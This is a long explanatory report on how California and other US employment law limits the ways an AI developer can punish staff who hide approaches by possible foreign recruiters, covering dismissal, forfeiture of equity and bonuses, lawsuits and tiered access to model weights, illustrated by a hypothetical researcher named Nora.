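- Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids dismissal because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
- Federal immigration law stops most employers from dismissing US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status.
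- The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects staff who report suspected law-breaking to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.
- The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) protects certain safety and security staff at frontier AI developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the state's AI safety rules.
- The National Labor Relations Act protects most staff below the rank of supervisor when they act together over pay or working conditions, including with an outside union.
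- Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, as set out in the California Code, forbid employers to control their staff's political activity by threatening dismissal.
- Sections 96(k) and 98.6 of the Labor Code deal with employees whom an employer punishes for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from its premises.

The last of these looks like the biggest obstacle to punishing someone over private dinners. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) lists a $10,000 penalty, payable to the employee, for breaking section 98.6. But in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp* (2003), the California Court of Appeal read section 96(k) as letting the state's Labor Commissioner enforce rights that already exist elsewhere. On that reading, Nora cannot win merely by showing that her dinners were lawful and took place in the evening.

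The whistleblower laws do more to constrain how a firm writes and applies its rule. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include some thefts of model weights. If one of them tells a federal agency about a catastrophic danger at the firm and does not report the meeting to the security team, the firm may not punish her for the disclosure. If she shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for independent, legitimate reasons. The sample clause therefore exempts dealings with regulators.

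Staff can also challenge a broad rule before the firm has dismissed anyone under it. In *Doe v. Google Inc.* (2020), a California Court of Appeal case, employees alleged that Google's confidentiality rules unlawfully prevented them from discussing pay and working conditions or reporting violations of the law. A rule that made staff report every conversation with an outsider about work would be open to a similar claim.

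Montana is the only state whose legislature has replaced at-will employment with a general requirement of good cause. The Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023) applies the requirement once an employee has finished probation, and its *Definitions* (2023) includes a "material or repeated violation" of an express written policy as good cause. A Montana firm with a written contact-reporting duty could probably dismiss Nora for hiding the offer. Without one, it would need another legitimate business reason. The dismissal could also be wrongful if the firm materially broke its own written procedures.

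### The IBM manager and her boyfriend

Virginia Rulon-Miller joined IBM in 1967 as a receptionist in Philadelphia. She earned a degree at night school, moved into sales and became one of the most successful sellers of office equipment in IBM's San Francisco office. The California Court of Appeal's 1984 ruling in *Rulon-Miller v. IBM Corp* records that in 1978 she met her annual sales quota by the fifth month.

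In 1976 she had met Matt Blum, an IBM account manager, and they began dating. He left the next year for QYX, a competitor, and moved to Philadelphia. When he came back in the summer of 1978, they started seeing each other again. Her colleagues knew, and so did her supervisor, Phillip Callahan. When he promoted her to marketing manager that year, he mentioned the relationship and told her he had no problem with it.

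In 1979 she received a $4,000 pay rise. A week later Callahan called her in, asked whether she was dating Blum and told her that the relationship was a conflict of interest. He gave her between a couple of days and a week to decide whether to stop seeing Blum or lose her management job. The next day he called her in again, said, "I'm making the decision for you," and removed her from management. When she said she thought he was dismissing her, he asked for her identity card and office key and told her to leave. IBM later maintained that he had only transferred her.

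IBM's own policies were a large part of her case. Thomas Watson Jr., a former chairman, had written to all managers that an employee's private conduct should concern the company only if it reduced the employee's ability to do the job, interfered with other people's work or seriously affected IBM's reputation. He told them to act only when the damage was clear beyond reasonable doubt.

The company relied instead on a manual that barred any "association" with competitors that might be thought to interfere with an employee's judgement. But Callahan admitted that no rule required staff to give up friends who had left for a competitor, and his superior confirmed that IBM had no policy against socialising with competitors. Blum was still playing for an IBM softball team.

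A jury awarded Rulon-Miller $100,000 in compensation and $200,000 in punitive damages for wrongful discharge and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the California Court of Appeal upheld both awards. The judges accepted that IBM could dismiss someone for a real conflict of interest, but found abundant evidence that Rulon-Miller had none. She sold typewriters and knew no secrets that would have helped QYX. IBM also argued that it could ask about the relationship because rumours about it might damage morale. The judges answered that this would allow an unfounded allegation to justify a dismissal.

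The court upheld the finding of emotional distress because of how Callahan had behaved. He had acted as though the relationship were news to him, offered her a choice and withdrawn it the next day.

### What the IBM case means for a reporting rule

IBM would have a better defence today. The appeal judges reasoned that every employer owes its staff a duty of fair dealing, which includes treating like cases alike. In *Guz*, the Supreme Court disapproved that reasoning to the extent that it limits dismissal beyond what the contract provides. A firm that has promised nothing about its employees' private lives should not lose on that ground now.

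The Watson memo would still be a problem for an employer, because a written policy can become part of the contract. An AI developer's handbook that promises to respect employees' private lives should also say that staff must still report certain contacts. *Guz* did not address emotional distress claims, which were the basis for Rulon-Miller's punitive damages. A manager who tells Nora to choose between Martin and her job, and then makes the decision for her, could expose the firm to the same kind of claim.

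An employer with a disclosure rule did much better in *Barbee*. Robert Barbee, the national sales manager of a car-finance company, began dating a member of his sales force in October 2000. Company policy required supervisors to tell management about any intimate relationship with a subordinate. The chief executive heard rumours and warned him that dating within the company was a bad idea. The following March, Barbee told his bosses only that he and the saleswoman had a "special relationship" and were very good friends. They told him that unless he ended it, one of the couple would have to resign. He replied that both wanted to stay at the company, and later conceded that his bosses had probably taken this as agreement to end the relationship. Soon afterwards he took her to a basketball tournament, and the company dismissed him.

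He sued for invasion of privacy and lost without a trial. The judges held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the relationship, partly because the policy and the warning had given him notice. They also relied on the employer's interest in preventing favouritism and sexual harassment, which would not apply to Nora's dinners with an outsider. *Barbee* therefore helps an AI developer mainly on the question of notice. A court would probably look harder at a firm's reasons for wanting to know about outside friendships.

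Nora's firm would have a stronger case than IBM had, because she has access to the model weights, Martin's offer concerned her work, and she gave a false answer to a direct question. The firm should dismiss her for that answer and not cite the friendship. It should also check whether anyone senior already knew. If her manager had met Martin and raised no objection, the firm would have some of the same difficulty IBM had with Callahan.

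### What dismissal costs Nora

Dismissal would end Nora's salary and her access to the firm's models and computing power. She might also lose unvested shares. How much else she loses depends on how quickly she can find similar work.

If a firm dismisses a researcher who knows how to train a leading model, a rival could hire her the next week, because California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop former employees from joining a competitor. The rival might never learn about Martin, or might decide that her skills matter more than an unanswered offer. An office manager dismissed for hiding the same offer could spend months looking for a job. The threat of dismissal is therefore likely to be weakest for the people whose knowledge a foreign intelligence service most wants.

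The threat of dismissal is much stronger for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. If Nora held an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, federal rules would usually give her up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. A new employer would have to interview her, make an offer and file a petition within that time. Her spouse and children might have to leave with her. If she had only recently begun an application for permanent residence through the firm, she might have to start again. An American colleague dismissed for the same lie might lose a few weeks' pay.

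The difference also makes consistent discipline more important. A firm that dismisses visa holders for hiding contacts but only warns Americans for the same thing gives the visa holders evidence for a discrimination claim.

### What dismissal costs the firm

The firm loses Nora's work and has to replace her, which may take months if few people have her skills. It can close her accounts and take back her laptop, but she will remember which training methods worked and which failed. Her confidentiality agreement still forbids her to reveal this, though the firm will have fewer ways of noticing if she does.

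By dismissing the employee, the firm also loses much of its ability to investigate Martin. While she works there, the firm can tell her to attend interviews and answer questions about him. After dismissal she can refuse, and her lawyer will probably advise her to. Her messages with Martin, which are on her own phone, could show what he asked about and which colleagues he mentioned, but the firm would generally have to sue to get them.

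Martin will probably hear that Nora has lost her job. If he is an intelligence officer, he may guess that the firm knows about him and send someone else to approach her colleagues. He may also approach Nora again. The $5,000 would be more tempting than it was at dinner, because she already had debts and now has no salary and no employer whose rules require her to report him.

To reduce some of these losses, the firm should finish its own inquiry and decide whether to call the FBI before it tells her she is fired. Agents may want her to stay in touch with Martin, which is easier to arrange while she still has the job that interested him. OpenAI kept Alfozan on until the day of his arrest, and by then the FBI had the evidence for its complaint.

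A firm could also offer the employee severance pay in return for continued help with the inquiry. The agreement would have to leave her free to speak to government agencies. Managers may dislike paying someone who lied to them, but without the payment they may learn nothing more about Martin.

### Why the next employer may never know

Nora's firm could try to warn other AI developers about her, but it would take legal risks in doing so.

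One risk is a defamation suit. Truth is a defence, so the firm is fairly safe if it says only that Nora gave a false answer about an offer of paid work, and can prove it. It would be much less safe if it suggested that she was working for a foreign government. California gives employers a qualified privilege when they answer a prospective employer's questions about a former employee's job performance, but they lose it if they speak with malice, which includes having no reasonable grounds for believing what they say. Even an accusation that the firm makes only to Nora can lead to a suit, because California courts have allowed claims by people who had to repeat a false accusation when they applied for other jobs.

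A firm has better protection when it reports a suspected crime to the police or the FBI, unless it knows the report is false or is reckless about whether it is true. But the FBI does not vet researchers for AI developers, so such a report may never reach the dismissed researcher's next employer.

The California Labor Code's *Section 1050* (2024) makes it a misdemeanour for an employer to use misrepresentation to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting another job. Related sections in the California Labor Code's *Reemployment Privileges* (2010) allow the former employee to sue for three times her losses, and make a company liable if it fails to take reasonable steps to stop its managers from using misrepresentation in this way.

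The same chapter allows an employer to give a truthful reason for a dismissal when someone specifically asks for it. If the firm calls a rival without being asked, that is initial evidence of a violation. So is a coded signal, such as a mark on a reference letter that conveys more than the words do. Under the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction, Nora would still have to prove that the firm knowingly made a false statement and meant to stop her from being hired. An honest warning should therefore be defensible in court, but few company lawyers would encourage a manager to call the rival.

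Praising her is also risky. Seyfarth describes a school district that commended a former employee's work with children and left out his sexual misconduct with them. A child he molested in his next job was able to sue the district for misrepresentation. That case involved physical harm to a child, and it is uncertain whether a company that lost trade secrets could make the same argument. Many employers avoid both problems by confirming only a person's job title and dates of employment.

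A shared list of people dismissed for hiding contacts would also raise antitrust questions. If AI developers agreed not to hire anyone on it, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict the labour market. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's staff, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle claims by employees. Developers could reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by exchanging only verified facts and deciding separately whom to hire. Whoever ran the list might also count as a consumer reporting agency under federal law and have to let people on it see and dispute their entries.

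Securities firms must tell an industry register why a broker left, but no such register exists for AI researchers. The law leaves more room for the new employer to ask. That employer could ask Nora whether any company has dismissed her for breaking a security rule, and get her written consent to ask her old firm the same question. If the new employer later found out that she had lied, it would have its own reason to dismiss her. With her consent, her old firm could answer truthfully at much less risk, if it was willing to give more than her job title and dates.

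## Withholding pay and shares, and suing

Nora's firm stops paying her from the day it dismisses her. It may also want to cancel money it has promised her or take back money it has paid, since a senior researcher's shares can be worth several times her salary. In California, the result depends mainly on whether she has already earned the money. Nora keeps her earned wages and usually her vested shares, which she owns because she has stayed for the required time. She usually loses her unvested shares. The firm may be able to recover part of a sign-on or retention bonus, but only if it wrote the right kind of agreement.

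### Earned wages

Even though Nora lied about Martin, the firm must pay her everything she has earned, including any unused vacation. Section 201 of California's Labor Code requires it to pay on the day it dismisses her. If she resigned without notice, section 202 would give it 72 hours.

The firm cannot take back wages it has already paid her, under section 221, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 221* (2024). It is also mostly barred from subtracting a debt from her last pay cheque. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Deductions* gives the example of a worker who borrows $500 from an employer, repays $50 from each pay cheque and resigns with $250 outstanding. The employer can deduct $50 from the final cheque but not the whole $250, even if the worker agreed in writing to have the full balance deducted.

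State wage orders appear to allow deductions for missing cash or equipment if the employee was dishonest or grossly negligent. The department cautions that even these deductions may conflict with the Labor Code. Nora has not lost any cash or equipment, so the exception would not help her firm.

Withholding her pay to pressure her would be expensive. An employer that wilfully pays final wages late owes a further day's pay for each day of delay, including weekends, up to 30 days. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Waiting time penalty*, an employer acts "wilfully" if it knowingly fails to pay, even without bad intent. A good-faith dispute about whether it owes any wages is a defence, but being short of cash or complaining that the employee owes the company money is not.

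### Unvested shares and the definition of cause

The main California authority on unvested shares is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5 per cent of his 1995 pay in shares of his employer's parent company, at a 25 per cent discount. He would own the shares outright after two years, but if he resigned or was dismissed for cause before then, he would lose both the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He resigned in March 1996 and lost 82 shares.

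Schachter accepted that he had lost the shares but argued that the company still owed him the pay. The court held that the company owed him no unpaid wages, because he had agreed to earn that part of his compensation by staying for two years and had not stayed that long. The judges contrasted this with vacation pay, which employees earn day by day and cannot forfeit.

Citigroup's plan treated employees better if the company dismissed them without cause. They lost their shares but got back the pay they had given up, without interest. The court thought this fitted the principle that one party to a contract may not prevent the other from completing it. It also cited state guidance that an employee dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to a proportionate share of a promised bonus.

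Technology companies usually grant shares on top of salary, and unvested shares usually lapse when the job ends, whatever the reason. Under such a plan, Nora's firm could cancel hers without proving cause. The definition of cause matters if her contract promises something extra to people dismissed without it. If the extra is another year's worth of shares, for example, whether she gets them could depend on which of these definitions the firm has used.

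- **"Fraud, a felony conviction, or wilful misconduct that materially harms the company."** Nora would probably get the shares, because the firm cannot show that her silence harmed it.
- **"A material breach of company policy."** She and the firm could argue for months about whether hiding one unanswered offer was material.
- **"Knowingly failing to report a contact that the security policy covers, or knowingly giving a false answer about one."** She would probably lose the shares, both for missing the deadline and for ticking "no" on the form.

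The last definition is the easiest to apply, but under it an employee would lose just as much for reporting a harmless contact a week late as for lying about a serious one. A firm could reserve this penalty for false answers and punish lateness more lightly. It should also decide in advance what happens if it learns of a contact after the employee has left. If it lays Nora off in February and learns about Martin in March, it can treat her departure as one for cause only if the plan covers facts discovered after an employee leaves.

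A new definition will often apply only to new grants, because equity plans commonly require the holder's consent to changes that make an existing grant worse. Dismissing someone on weak evidence the day before a large vesting date would also be unwise. In *Guz*, the state Supreme Court suggested that an employer might breach its duty of good faith by using a dismissal as a pretext to cheat someone out of pay she had clearly earned.

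Using a yearly bonus is simpler. The firm could make a truthful certification a condition of earning it. Under the reasoning in *Schachter*, an employee who does not meet the condition has not earned the bonus, so the firm would have no wages to take back. The firm would have to state the condition before the bonus year began, and it could not relabel part of her ordinary salary as a bonus after she had done the work.

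### Vested shares and the OpenAI dispute

Vested shares are much harder for the firm to take back. The California Supreme Court treated even Schachter's restricted shares as a form of wages. If Nora's shares have vested, taking them would look much like taking back wages already paid, although the law is less settled for shares than for cash. Some private companies reserve the right to buy back a former employee's shares. Buying Nora's at fair value would take little from her, but paying a token price would make a lawsuit likely.

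McDonald's and Kohl's have recovered large sums from chief executives over undisclosed relationships, but chief executives negotiate their contracts individually, and companies have more to recover from them than from most employees.

Employees and the public may object to such a threat before any court has considered it, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. The company's exit documents required departing staff to promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. When journalists published the terms in May, current and former staff protested. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not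 cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the promise.

Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. The Information later reported that OpenAI had removed the policy and, after similar steps by Anthropic, had updated its procedures for whistleblower complaints. By then California's SB 53 had given some AI staff specific protection. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin-based group, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

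An employee who hid an offer from Martin would attract less sympathy than one who criticised their employer. But OpenAI's staff objected to the company using equity they had already earned to control whom they talked to and what they said. A contact-reporting duty that put vested shares at risk would use equity in a similar way. Even if a firm had good security reasons for the duty, its staff might suspect it of wanting to know who had spoken to a journalist.

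### Sign-on and retention bonuses

Employers often pay a bonus on condition that the employee repays it if she leaves early. California has restricted these arrangements. The original law, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 692* (2025), covered contracts made from 1 January 2026 and barred most terms that make workers pay a debt, fee or penalty because their job has ended. An amending law, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), took effect on 30 September 2026. It suspended the restrictions for all of 2026, so they apply only to contracts made from 1 January 2027.

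In *California's TRAP Reset*, an employer-side analysis written shortly before the governor signed the amendment, Rosenquist warned that workers might still challenge 2026 agreements on other legal grounds. It is also unclear which rules apply to an agreement signed in 2026 and amended in 2027.

The restrictions exempt some bonuses that do not depend on job performance. The 2025 version exempted only payments at the start of employment. The amended version can also exempt retention bonuses if the employer meets all of these conditions.

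- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The employer tells the employee that she may consult a lawyer and gives her at least five business days to do so.
- She pays no interest, and the amount she owes falls in proportion to the time she has stayed, over a period of no more than two years.
- She can choose to receive the bonus at the end of that period instead, with no duty to repay it.
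- She left by her own choice, or the employer dismissed her for misconduct.

An employer that breaks the law owes each worker her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The firm cannot write its own definition of misconduct for this purpose, because the statute uses California's fairly narrow definition for deciding who may claim unemployment benefits. CalChamber's *‘Misconduct’ Not Automatic Cause for Denying Unemployment Benefits* lists a deliberately falsified timecard as typical misconduct, but not a good-faith error of judgement.

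Nora's false answer is probably misconduct. *Misconduct MC 140*, a California Employment Development Department guide for the officials who decide benefit claims, treats a dishonest act as misconduct if it was wilful, was connected with the work, and substantially harmed the employer or tended to do so. The employer need not have warned the employee first, but it cannot rely on dishonesty that it has knowingly tolerated in her or her colleagues. A good-faith misunderstanding of the question is not dishonesty.

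Her silence before she signed the form is less clearly misconduct. According to the California Employment Development Department's *Misconduct MC 45*, a first, isolated act of disregard for the employer's interests is ordinarily not enough unless something aggravates it, such as passing confidential information to a competitor. Merely looking for a job with a competitor is not misconduct. In one of the guide's examples, an insurance company's safety consultant received a conflict-of-interest form when he was hired and did not mention that he also worked full-time for another insurer. That was misconduct, but he had been drawing two salaries for the same hours, while Nora has only failed to mention an offer.

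These guides concern unemployment benefits, and a judge in a bonus dispute might weigh the facts differently. Even so, the firm could have cause under its own equity plan but be unable to recover the bonus.

### A fixed charge for each unreported contact

A clause under which anyone who fails to report a contact owes the firm $50,000 would probably be unenforceable, though a firm might prefer it for its simplicity.

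California's Civil Code allows the parties to a contract to set damages for a breach in advance, unless the amount was unreasonable when they made the contract. Courts treat the amount as an unenforceable penalty if it bears no reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have expected. Most unreported contacts cause no financial loss, but a few might lead to the theft of model weights worth billions of dollars. A $50,000 charge is far too much for a harmless contact and trivial for a theft on that scale, and its obvious purpose is to frighten people into reporting.

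The firm would also struggle to collect the $50,000, which it could not take from Nora's wages. If she signed the clause in 2027 or later and it made her pay because her job had ended, the new restrictions would normally forbid it, since they treat agreed damages as a prohibited cost. If she had to pay whether or not she kept her job, those restrictions might not apply, but the firm would still have to defend the amount.

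### New York's faithless-servant rule

New York employers have a stronger remedy. Under the state's faithless-servant rule, an employee may have to repay everything she earned while she was disloyal, even if the employer lost nothing.

The sums can be very large, as in *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron III* (2013), decided by a federal trial court in Manhattan. Joseph "Chip" Skowron managed hedge-fund investments for Morgan Stanley on a base salary of $1.5 million plus fees. In 2011 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to trade on inside information and admitted lying under oath to the Securities and Exchange Commission about having received it. He went to prison for five years. The criminal court ordered him to repay a fifth of his pay for the period, and Morgan Stanley sued for the rest.

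Skowron argued that he had admitted only one instance of insider trading and had never admitted lying to Morgan Stanley. Judge Shira Scheindlin answered that it was enough that he had made the trade, lied to the regulator and hidden both from his employer for years. The bank's code of conduct required staff to report their own possible violations promptly, which in her view made his silence worse. She ordered him to forfeit all $31,067,356.76 that the bank had paid him between April 2007 and December 2010, less what he owed under the criminal sentence. He could not keep the part he had earned honestly, because the bank had not paid him separately for each transaction.

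A written reporting duty can therefore strengthen an employer's claim in New York, but Skowron was hiding a crime at the centre of his job. The outcome for someone like Nora is much less certain. New York courts use two tests and have not settled which one applies. The stricter test requires disloyalty that runs through the most important part of the employee's work, and courts applying it have excused people for a single act. Under the looser test, failing to disclose an interest that would naturally influence the employee's conduct can be enough. Nora has not accepted Martin's money, so she may not yet have such an interest. If she took the $5,000 in secret and began writing, a New York employer could plausibly demand back the salary it had paid her since that day.

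*Payback Time* (2014), an article for employers by the law firm Orrick, includes California among the states that have adopted some form of the rule. California courts have denied commissions and fees to disloyal agents, such as property brokers, but section 221 would be an obstacle to recovering an employee's ordinary salary. A Californian AI developer therefore should not count on a result like Morgan Stanley's.

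The firm also cannot easily choose New York law in the contract, as Morgan Stanley did. Under Section 925 of the California Labor Code, employees who live and work in the state can generally cancel a clause that was a condition of the job and would deprive them of the protection of California law. This does not apply to employees whose own lawyers negotiated the clause, who may include some very senior researchers. Section 925 also does not cover staff who live and work in New York, so an employee there could lose years of salary over an unreported payment, while a colleague in San Francisco could lose none for the same conduct.

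### What a lawsuit over secrets has to prove

If Nora's firm thinks she has told Martin something valuable, it can sue her. Her dinners with him would be part of the evidence, but they would not be enough.

For a trade-secret claim, the firm must identify information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, and show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must then show that Nora acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly. Under California's statute, the firm must describe the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from her about it. A vague fear that she discussed "how we train models" would not be enough. A log showing that she copied a training plan an hour before dinner, followed by a message from Martin thanking her for it, would be strong initial evidence.

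The firm can sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement even if the information was not a trade secret, but it has to show that she disclosed or misused something the agreement protects. It could also sue her for breaking the promise to report contacts, if that promise is part of her contract. It would then have to show what it lost because she didn't report. If Martin learned nothing, the firm's only loss may be the cost of the investigation, and a court might not award even that. The lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered, and it would make the approach public.

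An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is often more useful than damages because the firm can ask for one as soon as it has evidence that Nora is about to misuse a secret. In an urgent case, a judge may grant a temporary order within days. The order could require her to return files, let an expert inspect her laptop and not disclose a particular training method. If she disobeyed, the court could fine or jail her. The court would have far less power over Martin if he had gone home, and no order would reliably recover model weights that someone had already copied overseas.

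### Why California rejects "inevitable disclosure"

Even without evidence that Nora has taken anything, the firm may worry about what she remembers. In some states it could argue that she would inevitably use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that argument from PepsiCo and upheld an order that kept a former manager out of his new job at Quaker for several months.

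The California Court of Appeal rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lockmaker Schlage, left for a similar job at its direct competitor, Kwikset. Schlage argued that he could not do the new job without relying on what he knew about its prices and plans. The court held that an employee's knowledge is not a substitute for proof that he has misused a secret or threatens to. Otherwise, the employer would gain the benefit of a non-compete agreement that the employee had never signed and that California would not have enforced.

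Federal trade-secret law also prevents judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what she knows. If a rival hires Nora, her old firm cannot block the job just because she remembers which training runs failed. The same is true if Martin's clients hire her openly as a consultant in California, unless export controls or some other law forbids the work. The firm would need evidence that she threatens to reveal trade secrets, such as a message offering to describe those runs.

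### What one engineer stands to lose

Martin also made his offer to Tom, an invented engineer at the same firm who has a much larger pay package. Tom earns $500,000 a year. He has $1 million in vested shares and $1.8 million in unvested shares, which vest evenly over the next three years. In January 2027 he received a $200,000 retention bonus under an agreement that meets all the new conditions and covers two years. In July 2027 the firm learns that he gave a false answer about Martin and dismisses him.

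He has three-quarters of the retention period left, so he would owe three-quarters of the bonus, or $150,000, if his lie counts as misconduct. The table assumes that it does, that his unvested shares lapse whenever he leaves, and that share prices do not change. In the last column, a rival gives him new shares worth as much as the ones he lost.

| | Dismissed with cause | Dismissed without cause | Dismissed with cause, then hired by a rival |
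|---|---|---|---|
| Salary already earned | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Vested shares ($1 million) | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Unvested shares ($1.8 million) | Loses them | Loses them | Loses them, but receives $1.8 million in new shares |
| Retention bonus ($200,000) | Repays $150,000 | Keeps it | Repays $150,000 |
| **Total loss** | **$1.95 million** | **$1.8 million** | **$150,000** |

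Under this plan, a finding of cause costs Tom only $150,000, because he loses the unvested shares either way. If his contract gave an extra year of vesting to people dismissed without cause, then in the middle column he would keep $600,000 of those shares and lose $1.2 million. The finding would then cost him $750,000, and he would have good reason to hire a lawyer and dispute the definition of cause.

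The firm has to pay him his last two weeks' salary, about $19,200, in full, ask him separately to repay the $150,000 bonus, and sue if he refuses. If it held back the salary for 30 days, it could owe him that salary plus a penalty of roughly $57,700, which is 30 days' pay at about $1,923 a day ($500,000 divided by 52 weeks and then by five days).

The rival's offer changes Tom's position most. New shares may take four years to vest instead of three, and they could lose value, so he would not be quite as well off as the table suggests. But the rival could also cover the $150,000 with a sign-on bonus of its own. Even if his old firm imposed the largest financial penalty available to it, he might be without a salary for only a few weeks.

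## Removing access and other penalties short of dismissal

If Nora's firm dismisses her, a rival may hire her within weeks, and the firm loses its best source of information about Martin. It could instead keep her but move her to a lower access tier, without access to the weights. This is the closest a private employer can come to revoking a security clearance.

This works only if the firm already has tiers. As well as limits on each employee's access, the Frontier Model Forum recommends making two or more administrators cooperate on critical operations. An AI developer might have four tiers, each including the ones before it:

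- office systems and released models;
- unreleased models, which staff can query but not copy;
- training code and research results;
- the weights themselves.

Nora is in the top tier. Some barriers between tiers are physical. According to a *Financial Times* report that Constantin relays, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces". *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer.

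### How a firm would lower Nora's access

A credible tip about Martin's offer is enough to justify suspending Nora's access during the investigation. The suspension should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, unless someone senior renews it in writing. Otherwise she could lose her access indefinitely over an untested suspicion.

Lowering her tier as a penalty requires better evidence, and the *Cotran* standard would be sensible. A small panel from security, personnel and legal should decide instead of her manager, who needs her work and may want to forgive her.

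Nuclear regulation offers a useful model, because private companies in that industry decide who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. A rule on radioactive materials in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, allows only officials named by the company to make these decisions. Before making a final decision against a worker, the company must let the worker correct and explain the findings of its background investigation.

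The panel should set a period, such as six months, and tell Nora how she can regain her access. She might have to give a full account of her dealings with Martin, turn down his offer and attend a second interview. If she can't regain her access, she will probably start looking for another job.

An employee who loses access also needs a way to appeal. Nuclear plant operators must tell a worker why they have refused or revoked access, accept further information and provide an objective review. The review can be internal if it is impartial and independent, and the worker has no access while it is under way. An AI developer could assign the review to an executive from another department and allow two weeks for it. The government's procedure for nuclear clearances is slower and more formal. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.10.22 Notice to individual* allows 20 days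 for a written answer and offers a hearing.

The firm should word its appeal procedure carefully because, under *Guz*, written procedures can become binding promises. The appeal policy of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lets certain people challenge a refusal but does not "require unescorted access for any person". A firm could likewise promise Nora a review without promising her any particular tier.

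### How this compares with losing a clearance

The firm can close Nora's accounts in minutes and finish the process in weeks. The government can also suspend access quickly, but its final decision may take years. The firm can restore her access the day it clears her, whereas a contractor's employee who loses a clearance case generally has to wait a year to reapply.

The firm's decision is much narrower because it covers only the firm's systems. If Nora moves to another AI developer, her new employer can give her access to its weights on her first day without knowing that her old firm had revoked her access to theirs.

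One company's decision to deny a worker access can affect that worker at other companies if a regulator arranges it. The nuclear power plant rule on eCFR requires people applying for unescorted access to disclose any earlier denial and to let plant operators share information about them. Operators can refuse access to anyone who hides an earlier denial. The system works because federal law makes every operator take part. AI developers have no equivalent, and a private version would raise the same defamation and antitrust problems as a shared list of dismissed staff.

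Nora's career may still suffer, because she would miss the most important projects and her knowledge of the newest models would soon be out of date. But her job title might not change, and outsiders might never find out. Losing access is therefore less frightening than losing a clearance, and easier to recover from.

Lowering Nora's access protects model weights much better than it protects research. RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes the weights, which a firm can keep in one secure place, from the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Nora would keep everything she already knows, and she would still have lunch with colleagues who know the latest techniques.

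### When losing access amounts to losing the job

Suppose Nora studies how the unreleased model works internally. She cannot do that without access to the weights, but the firm could move her to testing released models, which is real work. An engineer who maintains the servers that hold the weights may have nothing left to do if he loses access. If the firm keeps paying him but gives him no work, it has in practice dismissed him.

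California courts treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer deliberately created or knowingly allowed conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to resign. The state Supreme Court held in 1994 that a demotion alone does not meet this test, even with a pay cut. If Nora met it, she would still need to show that the firm had an unlawful reason or had broken a promise, because it could have dismissed her outright.

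An employee who loses access might have a discrimination claim without resigning. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in the case of a St Louis police sergeant whose department had moved her out of its intelligence unit. It held that an employee who alleges a discriminatory transfer has to show only some harm to the terms of her employment, not serious harm. A firm that reduces the access of Chinese-born staff for failing to report contacts, but excuses other staff for the same failure, could therefore face a claim even if it cuts nobody's pay.

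Contracts can also make a demotion risky or expensive. In 1995 the California Supreme Court sided with two engineers whom the utility PG&E had demoted, partly over their outside consulting business. PG&E's disciplinary policy had implied that it would demote people only for good cause. Some executives' contracts also let them resign with severance if the company substantially reduces their duties, so demoting them could cost the firm as much as dismissing them without cause. If Nora held an H-1B visa, the firm might have to file an amended petition before substantially changing her duties.

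### Milder steps

**A security interview** is the least severe response, and often the most useful, because the firm learns about Martin. It requires an interviewer who knows how intelligence officers recruit. Ma quotes Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management company, as saying that demand for such people exceeds supply. A smaller developer may have to hire an outside adviser, in which case California's background-check law could apply.

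**Retraining** suits someone who misunderstood the rule. It would do little for Nora if she knew perfectly well what the form was asking.

**A written warning** tells the employee what she did wrong and what will happen if she does it again. If the firm later has to dismiss her, the warning is evidence that she knew the rule. A warning alone does not protect the model's weights.

**Reassignment** can move an employee away from the work that interests an outsider without lowering her general access tier. If Martin wants to know how the firm plans training runs, the firm could move Nora to a different project. It should tell her whether the move is a precaution or a punishment, because she will probably assume the latter.

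**Loss of a bonus** costs her money without costing the firm an employee, provided that the firm made the bonus conditional in advance.

### A scale of penalties

The table applies these steps to four versions of Nora's conduct. The periods are suggestions, and someone with less access might need a shorter restriction.

| What Nora did | Her access | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest oversight:** she told her manager about the offer and thought that was enough | Restored once the security team has checked her account | Security interview and retraining |
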